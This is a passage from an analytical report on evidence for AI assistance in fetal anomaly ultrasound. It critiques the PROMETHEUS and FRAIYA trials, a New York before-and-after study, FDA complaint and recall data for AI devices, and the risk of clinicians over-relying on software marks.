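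## Randomised trials during live scans

In a live scan, unlike in a reader study, the sonographer can respond to the software by moving the probe and taking another image. PROMETHEUS was the first randomised trial to test AI assistance during live scans of both healthy and malformed fetuses. Day and colleagues ran it at a London teaching hospital and published it in March 2025.

Two earlier studies came close to being randomised trials during live scans. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* (2023), Lin, Zhou and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 36 ultrasound specialists, who read 709 stored brain images and videos instead of scanning patients. Their accuracy was 73% without the software, 80% when they used it from the start and 82% when they read each case unaided before using it. Reading unaided first took 11 seconds per case, compared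 with 7 for concurrent use, so Lin and colleagues preferred concurrent use, which is also how the FDA cleared BioticsAI's software to be used. *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan* (2021), a pilot by the PROMETHEUS group, used live scans of 23 women but did not randomise anyone, and all the fetuses were normal. AI assistance saved an average of 7.6 minutes per scan.

### How PROMETHEUS worked

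On each study day, the team invited three pregnant women, two with a healthy fetus and one whose fetus had a heart defect. A random-number tool assigned one of that day's two sonographers to scan with AI and the other to scan in the standard way. Each woman had both scans, one after the other. In total, 78 women and 58 sonographers took part, and 26 of the women were carrying a fetus with a heart defect.

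Every woman was scanned twice, once with each method, so an awkwardly placed fetus or a subtle defect could make both scans harder. The two sonographers still differed in skill, and randomisation balances such differences only on average. They did not know which fetuses had a defect or that the trial was about hearts, but they knew a malformation was possible.

The AI tool was a computer attached to a GE ultrasound machine. It received the live video, recognised 13 standard planes as they appeared and saved images of them. It also took two measurements of the head, one of the abdomen and one of the thigh bone. A tablet showed the sonographer how many images the tool had saved for each plane. After the scan, the sonographer accepted the tool's suggested image for each plane or chose from eight others. In the standard scans, sonographers saved one image per plane themselves and took each measurement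 three times.

BioticsAI's software also recognises 13 planes, but only one is a heart view, the four-chamber view, whereas the PROMETHEUS tool had four. BioticsAI's software also takes no measurements and works on images that the sonographer has already captured. With both products, the clinician has to recognise any malformation.

### Defects found and missed

Day and colleagues counted a scan as positive for a heart defect if the report described a heart view as abnormal or not seen and the sonographer referred the woman to a specialist. They did a second count that included malformations elsewhere in the body.

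| | AI-assisted scan | Standard scan | Difference in percentage points (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart defects: sensitivity | 80.8% (21 of 26) | 76.9% (20 of 26) | 3.8 (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| Heart defects: specificity | 100% (52 of 52) | 92.3% (48 of 52) | 7.7 (−0.6 to 16.0) |
| All malformations: sensitivity | 88.9% (24 of 27) | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 7.4 (−15.9 to 30.7) |
| All malformations: specificity | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 92.2% (47 of 51) | 5.9 (−3.8 to 15.5) |

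All four differences favour the AI-assisted scan, but all four intervals include zero, so chance could explain any of them.

The trial's abstract gives the percentages for all malformations, which slightly overstate the tool's performance. Counting all malformations adds only one affected fetus, but it adds three detections for the AI-assisted scans and two for the standard scans. The added fetus explains one detection for each method. Another fetus had a second anomaly as well as its heart defect, and both methods found that anomaly, which could explain one more detection each. The remaining AI-assisted detection was most likely a false suspicion.

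Sonographers wrongly suspected an anomaly outside the heart in four fetuses, all during AI-assisted scans: clubfoot in two, unusually bright bowel in one and cleft lip in one. Three of these fetuses had a heart defect. If a sonographer missed the heart defect but referred the woman for a nonexistent clubfoot, the scan would apparently still count as having found a malformation. The heart-only results avoid this problem.

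In those results, the AI-assisted scans found just one more defect than the standard scans, but the two methods disagreed on seven of the 26 fetuses, going by the p-value of 0.705 in the preprint by Day and colleagues. The AI-assisted scans alone found four defects, and the standard scans alone found three. Two sonographers scanning the same woman without AI might well disagree as often.

The evidence for a gain in specificity is also weak. The preprint reported the gain as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the interval in the published article just includes zero. The result depends on four false alarms about the heart, all in standard scans. If each were equally likely to occur with either method, all four would occur with the same method one time in eight. The same odds apply to the four false alarms about other parts of the body, which all occurred in AI-assisted scans. Neither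 pattern is good evidence that the tool changes the number of false alarms.

### What a 25-point margin allows

The trial's original hypothesis, given in its ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), was that AI assistance would improve the detection of anomalies. The published analysis tests the weaker claim that the AI-assisted scan is non-inferior, meaning not worse than the standard scan by more than a margin chosen in advance.

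Non-inferiority tests exist because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. To claim non-inferiority, researchers must show that the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Day and colleagues set the margin at 25 percentage points. The interval for sensitivity to heart defects extends down to −18.9 points, so the tool passed.

A margin of 25 points is very wide for a screening test. If standard scans find 77% of heart defects, as they did in this trial, the interval means AI-assisted scans could find anywhere from 58% to almost all of them. Day and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could have missed smaller differences that matter to patients. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would require about 540 fetuses with heart defects instead of 26, assuming the same trial design and rate of disagreement between methods.

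The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Heart defects affect about 1% of pregnancies but a third of those in the trial. Including so many affected pregnancies made the trial feasible but, as in the reader studies, may have made the sonographers more suspicious than usual. The sonographers had all volunteered, and each scanned no more than three women.

Specialists had already diagnosed every heart defect in the trial, and 24 of the 26 affected women had been referred to them for a suspected defect. The sample therefore contained few of the defects that routine screening misses, which are the ones a new tool would need to find. The scans took place at about 25 weeks on average, several weeks later than a routine anatomy scan, so the hearts were larger. Twelve of the 26 fetuses had a right-sided or double aortic arch, and only one had hypoplastic left heart syndrome, perhaps partly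 because the trial excluded women who planned a termination.

All the scans took place at one hospital on one model of ultrasound machine. Nine of the 27 authors were founders and shareholders of Fraiya, a company set up to sell the technology.

### Time and workload

The evidence on time is much stronger. The median AI-assisted scan took 11.4 minutes and the median standard scan 19.7. The mean difference was 9.3 minutes (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 11.1), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The median AI-assisted scan was about 1.7 times as fast as the standard one, or 1.5 times including the report, though King's College London's *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly* described this as "almost twice as quickly".

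The time saving could be smaller in an ordinary clinic. Sonographers in the standard group had to take every measurement three times, as professional guidance recommends, but Day and colleagues note that many sonographers measure only once. The trial also used a shortened examination that left out the placenta, the cervix, the fluid around the fetus and Doppler imaging of blood flow. The tool does not speed up those tasks, so the same number of minutes saved would be a smaller share of a full examination.

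These results lend little support to BioticsAI's claim of saving eight minutes per patient, although the numbers are similar. In the earlier pilot, the time saved corresponded to pauses when the sonographer would otherwise have frozen the screen to save an image or take a measurement, and a sonographer using BioticsAI's software still has to do both. BioticsAI attributes its saving to documentation, but the median reporting time in PROMETHEUS was 4.0 minutes without AI, and a clinic with similar reporting times could not save eight minutes there. The median with AI was 3.9 minutes, which includes time spent reviewing the tool's images that may have cancelled out a saving elsewhere.

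Sonographers also found the AI-assisted scans less demanding. They rated each scan on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering mental effort, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects of workload. The median score was about 35 with AI and 46.5 without. Day and colleagues compare this reduction to moving from the middle of the range of scores published for fields such as air traffic control to the lowest quarter. On a second questionnaire, about mental effort alone, the median was 5 out of 9 with AI and 6 without.

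The sonographers knew which method they were using, and anyone who expected AI to make the work easier may have rated the AI method more generously. But they had only 15 minutes of training on the prototype, and with practice they might have found the work even easier.

### The quality of the saved images

The AI-assisted scans were faster but produced worse images. After the trial, fetal medicine specialists judged whether each saved image was good enough to assess the relevant conditions, without knowing which method had produced it. For each of the 13 planes, a smaller share of the AI-assisted images was acceptable. The preprint also reports results from a newer model, which the team later applied to the recordings to rank images by quality. The table shows the share of acceptable images for seven of the planes.

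| Plane | Standard scan | AI, as used in the trial | AI, with the newer quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chamber heart | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Right outflow tract | 79% | 51% | 67% |
| Transventricular (brain) | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Transcerebellar (brain) | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| Spine, lengthwise | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Thigh bone | 90% | 87% | 94% |

The newer model fixed the problem for some planes, which suggests that the tool had recorded good images but offered the sonographer the wrong ones. Five planes, including the left outflow tract and the lengthwise view of the spine, were still significantly worse than in the standard scans.

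This matters for any software that counts planes. The tablet could show that the tool had saved several four-chamber images even though experts would have rejected the one that went into the record. In the trial, poor saved images may have done little harm, because the sonographers also watched the live scan and made the diagnosis themselves. In the United States, a physician often reads the saved images later, so the same drop in quality could lead to missed defects. BioticsAI's software avoids part of this risk because the sonographer chooses when to capture an image.

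The tool's repeated automatic measurements agreed with each other more closely than a sonographer's repeated measurements did. For head circumference, the tool and the sonographers differed by an average of 4.9 mm, and the trial had no independent measurement to determine which was right.

Prototype failures interrupted reporting or image saving for 11 of the 78 women, leaving 67 for some analyses. When the reporting system failed, the team recorded the sonographers' spoken conclusions, so the detection results still cover all 78.

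The main outcome of a French trial is image quality. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's register entry, a clinic in Toulouse is randomising 50 women to a standard scan or one with Live View Assist, a Samsung feature that recognises views in real time, captures them and ticks them off a list. The researchers will test whether the feature's images of 20 required views are non-inferior to those a sonographer takes. The trial was recruiting in March 2026 and was expected to finish that June. With so few participants, it can provide little evidence about missed malformations.

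### A second opinion from recorded clips

The PROMETHEUS tool labelled every frame of video, so the team could also use it to extract short clips of the heart for a specialist to review later. Usually only one person assesses a fetal scan, whereas two people commonly read each image in British breast screening. A second reviewer would need about 20 minutes to watch a whole recording.

Day and colleagues tested the idea on 48 of the fetuses from the trial, half of which had a heart defect. For each of five heart views, software picked the nine best frames and saved the five seconds of video around each, merging clips that overlapped. Five heart specialists who had not scanned the women reviewed these clips and, separately, the still images from the standard scans. They marked each case as normal, abnormal or uncertain.

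The table shows the results when either the original sonographer or the second reviewer could raise an alarm, with "uncertain" counted as normal.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scan alone | 79.2% | 91.7% | – |
| With second review of still images | 89.2% | 83.3% | 1 minute |
| With second review of AI-selected clips | 97.5% | 76.7% | 3.75 minutes |

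The clips helped reviewers find nearly all the defects. One reason may be that the still images were incomplete. Sonographers had saved no three-vessel-and-trachea view for seven of the 48 fetuses, whereas the tool produced at least one clip labelled as that view for every fetus.

False alarms also increased greatly. In 10,000 pregnancies, 1% of them with a heart defect, these percentages would mean about 18 more defects found and nearly 1,500 more false alarms, or about 80 false alarms for each extra defect found. Day and colleagues consider the specificity too low for current clinical use. The team suggests that training for reviewers could reduce the false alarms. But heart specialists are scarce, and a national screening programme might have to rely on less specialised reviewers.

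The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat five specialists' opinions on the same 24 affected fetuses as 120 separate cases. The standard scan found 19 of the 24 defects, and the article gives an interval of 71% to 86% for its sensitivity. For 24 fetuses, the interval should be about 58% to 93%.

### The FRAIYA trial

The same group is now testing both ideas in routine care. ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026, registration number ISRCTN11223725) describes a trial of about 9,500 women attending their routine mid-pregnancy scan. Half will have a standard scan, and the rest will have one with FraiyaScan, which automates image capture and measurement, followed by an expert review supported by a second product, FraiyaDetect.

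The two primary outcomes are scan duration and the detection rate of congenital anomalies. Researchers will follow each pregnancy until the baby is six weeks old and compare the scan's findings with diagnoses made by specialists or after birth. This should reveal defects that both the sonographer and the AI missed. PROMETHEUS could not reveal such defects because it recruited only women whose fetuses already had a diagnosis or a confirmed normal heart. The researchers will also count referrals, repeat scans and false alarms.

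The trial will take place at five hospitals in London, Liverpool and Kent. It excludes twin pregnancies, high-risk pregnancies and fetuses with a known anomaly, so its participants will resemble a screening population far more closely than those in PROMETHEUS. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, awarded the trial £1.75 million, according to King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* (2025). The researchers will also assess whether the tools are worth their cost to the National Health Service.

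Even 9,500 women may be too few to detect a modest improvement. King's College London estimates that about 2% of UK pregnancies involve a congenital abnormality, which would give roughly 95 affected fetuses in each group, or fewer after the exclusions. If standard scans find half of them, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the AI-assisted process found about 70%. For heart defects alone, there would be about half as many cases, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large improvement.

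If detection improves, it may be hard to tell why, because women in the AI group get both a different kind of scan and a second expert opinion. The follow-up study suggests that the second opinion could account for most of any gain. A third group, in which an expert reviewed standard scans, could have separated the two effects. The result for scan duration will be easier to interpret because the expert review happens after the scan.

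This also limits what FRAIYA can show about BioticsAI's software, which offers neither automatic capture nor a second expert review. A trial of the software would need to compare scans with and without its checklist. It would also need to count how often a red mark led the sonographer to obtain a missing view, and how often that view revealed a defect.

FRAIYA is running later than planned. In September 2025 the team expected to start in clinics that November and have results in early 2027. According to the register, the first participant joined on 8 April 2026, and King's College London's *King's spinout launches study into AI-assisted ultrasound scans* (2026) reported in May that scanning had begun. In June 2026 the register still listed the trial as recruiting, with enrolment due to end on 5 April 2027 and the trial on 30 June 2027. Those dates are difficult to reconcile with the planned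 follow-up, because a woman who joins at her 20-week scan in April 2027 will not have a six-week-old baby until about October. Complete results on detection are therefore unlikely before the end of 2027.

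## What has been observed in clinics

Until FRAIYA reports its results, evidence about AI in routine fetal scanning has to come from clinics that already use it and from the problems their staff report. There is very little evidence of this kind about BioticsAI's product. In April 2026, TechCrunch's *FDA approval, fundraising, and the reality of building in healthcare*, an article about a podcast interview with Bustami, reported that the company was "beginning to roll out its technology in hospitals" but did not name any. In October 2023, Startmate had described the product as rolling out in Australian hospitals, where it did not need US clearance.

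As of December 2026, no hospital in either country appears to have publicly said it uses the software, and no clinical results or second FDA filing have appeared. In about May 2026, *Bioticsai, Inc*, a directory page that tracks 510(k) decisions, listed only the December 2025 clearance, but it would not show an application still under review. It is unconfirmed whether the FDA's databases contain any complaint or recall involving the software. Even if they contain none, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the product has been on the US market for less than a year.

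### A New York centre before and after

The most relevant observations concern BrightHeart's heart software. In February 2026, Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues presented results from a New York ultrasound centre that specialises in high-risk pregnancy (*Poster Session 3*). They looked back at 1,449 anatomy scans performed at 18 to 24 weeks over three phases. In the first phase, the sonographers had no AI. In the second, a tool checked during the scan whether they had recorded the four-chamber view and both outflow tracts, with two seconds of video as the standard. In the third, the software also marked eight findings that can indicate a severe heart defect.

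Before the centre introduced the software, 59.5% of scans met the standard for completeness (95% confidence interval 54.4 to 64.3). Two months afterwards, 91.0% did (88.5 to 93.1). Average scan length did not change significantly.

Chance cannot explain a rise of more than 30 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The centre may have hired staff, bought machines or changed its protocol during the same months. Training on the new tool would have reminded everyone which three views to record, and sonographers tend to take more care when they know someone is counting their views. The measure may also have favoured the later phases, because nobody had asked sonographers to meet its two-second standard at the start. A good outflow view saved then as a still picture or a one-second clip would have failed.

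Randomly assigning sonographers or clinic days to scanning with or without the software would have dealt with most of these problems. So would introducing it at several clinics on different dates, because an improvement after each introduction would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The rise was large and fast enough that the prompts probably caused a good part of it, but the study can't show how much.

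The second result is harder to interpret. Among scans of fetuses without a heart abnormality, the share flagged as suspicious fell from 4.8% to 1.5% once the marks for suspicious findings were visible. It is unclear from the abstract whether the clinicians or the software raised the flags. If the clinicians did, the marks may have reassured them about normal hearts that looked odd. If the software did, running unseen in the earlier phases, the share may have fallen because sonographers who saw an alarm recorded the view again until it cleared. Recording again is good practice when the first clip was at a poor angle, but it could also remove a real warning. The confidence interval for the lower figure (0.7% to 3.3%) is about what six flagged scans out of 390 would give, so the result depends on very few cases.

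Lam-Rachlin and colleagues do not report how many defects the centre found or missed. At the rates given earlier for the general population, 1,449 pregnancies would include only four to seven severe heart defects, far too few to compare across three phases. They also don't explain in the abstract how they established that a heart was normal. If they relied on the scan, a missed defect would count as a normal heart correctly left unflagged.

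None of the 12 authors lists BrightHeart as an employer, but four of them also appear alongside BrightHeart staff in *Oral Plenary Session 1*, which presented the company's reader study.

The rise in completeness is the encouraging part for BioticsAI, because its software also points out missing views. The centre's sonographers could evidently find most of the missing views once prompted to look. But BioticsAI's software would give a less specific prompt, because it does not identify the outflow views separately.

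### The complaint about Sonio Detect

In June 2025 the FDA received a report that Sonio Detect, BioticsAI's predicate, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* brought it to wider attention in February 2026. (One caption in the article dates the complaint to June 2022, but that must be a mistake, since the FDA first cleared the product in July 2023.)

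The complaint did not allege that any patient was harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, did not answer Reuters' questions about the product.

The passage Reuters quotes doesn't show whether the software was faulty, and it doesn't give the number of images affected or the software version. Some mislabelling is normal even when the product works as tested. In Sonio's test of version 2, probably the version in use at the time, the software reported brain structures about 5% of the time when they were not visible. The complaint may reflect these ordinary errors, perhaps on a batch of difficult images, or a fault in the software. The FDA cleared version 3 nine months later, but it clears a new version by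 comparing it with a predicate device, not by ruling on complaints.

### How the FDA's reports work

The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer must file one, generally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and clinicians and patients can file reports voluntarily. Nobody has to show that the device was at fault, because the purpose is to pick up possible problems early.

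Because of that openness, a report cannot prove anything by itself. According to Reuters, the FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them and that several may describe the same incident. At least 16 reports were about the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the reports alone are not enough to refute it.

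The MAUDE database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains neither the total number of errors nor the number of scans. Ten complaints about a product could come from a thousand scans or a million, and for every user who complains, there may be one or hundreds who noticed a mistake and didn't report it.

A user who suspects a fault often can't learn from the public record how many errors to expect. Researchers who reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 found that 47% did not describe a study design and 96% gave no patient demographics. BioticsAI's summary is better than most on these points. Its test had close to the median number of patients, which was about 300 among the summaries that gave a number, but it used only one site, compared with a median of four.

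### Reports and recalls across AI devices

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may have little to do with AI, because the list includes large machines in which AI is one component. More than two-thirds of the 266 reports in an earlier analysis of AI devices involved mammography machines, and the injuries included patients struck by a moving scanner arm.

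Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with applications for AI devices after losing key staff. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit had left. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting specialists in the field.

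Recalls are firmer evidence than complaints because a manufacturer or the FDA has accepted that something needs correcting. A recall doesn't always mean withdrawal from the market, and for software the remedy may be an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices were too new to have had later recalls.

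Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues counted tests on stored data as validation, so BioticsAI's standalone test would probably qualify.

In a later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices. The rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, which is what BioticsAI sells. Even the lower figure may miss some faults. Lee and colleagues note that their own count excludes software updates not labelled as recalls, and a company can correct a cloud-based product remotely.

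In Ren and colleagues' data, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of problems with how people used them, more than for any other type of problem. They also conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not establish that these problems caused the recalls.

### A mistake that nobody reports

Suppose a fetus has an abnormally small left ventricle. The software finds the ventricle and marks it green, the sonographer takes this as reassurance and moves on, and a doctor diagnoses the defect after birth. This could be the most serious harm that a completeness check causes, and the FDA would probably never learn of it. The software does what the agency cleared it to do, so there is no malfunction to report. The diagnosis comes months later, perhaps at another hospital, where doctors know that screening misses about half of serious heart defects.

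The problem might not show up in a clinic's own statistics either. Suppose a clinic scans 5,000 women a year, 50 of them carrying a fetus with a heart defect, and misses half of those defects. Misplaced trust in green marks might raise the number missed each year from 25 to 27, but chance alone typically moves that number by about five.

In the analysis of 266 reports, only 7% concerned a mistake in using the device, but 56% of those involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of reports about the device itself. Part of the difference may be that people seldom report a user's mistake unless someone gets hurt. If so, harmless mistakes, which could serve as warnings, go unrecorded.

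Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. A green mark beside a malformed structure could lead a sonographer to make the second error. No one knows how often this would happen. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review written for sonographers, notes that nobody has yet given them deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. In *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects*, Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024) wrote that the effect of AI advice on people who screen fetal hearts had not previously been studied.

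The reader study of Sonio Suspect offers some evidence from stored ultrasound images. The physicians repeated most of the software's misses, but not all of these errors can be blamed on the software. Without help, the physicians missed nearly half of the abnormal images, and they would probably have missed a larger share of those hard enough that the software missed them too. The results for false alarms are less reliable, because *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* states both that readers followed 76% of them and that they did not follow 30%, which adds up to more than 100%.

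*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that recorded each pathologist's diagnosis with and without AI, so errors the AI introduced could be separated from errors the pathologist had already made. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one, while 477 readings in the whole trial went from wrong to right.

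Other experiments have found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably raised the higher figures. The test was also unusually severe, because the AI was wrong in 30% of cases after a flawless start.

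A tool that colours images for eye doctors may be a closer parallel to BioticsAI's software, which doesn't propose a diagnosis. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study based on observation and interviews, found that the colours influenced most of the doctors. When one image was yellow and the rest green, two of them would check the yellow one, and another described going through images slightly faster. But one doctor had seen the system miss signs of disease and did not trust it enough to ignore the green images. The study was small and did not measure missed diagnoses, but it suggests how colours could steer a sonographer's attention towards the red marks and away from a green structure with the wrong shape.

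*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that they relied on AI more under time pressure and that professional experience seemed to reduce this reliance. Staff may therefore check the software's output least in busy clinics that adopt it to save time.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound*, a study of what sonographers and obstetricians expect from AI, warns of reluctance to use it as well as over-reliance. A sonographer tired of false red marks may dismiss a correct one and never capture a view that would have shown a defect. A clinic could look for both kinds of mistake by comparing the marks on each scan with the diagnoses made after birth, if it had kept the software's original, uncorrected marks.
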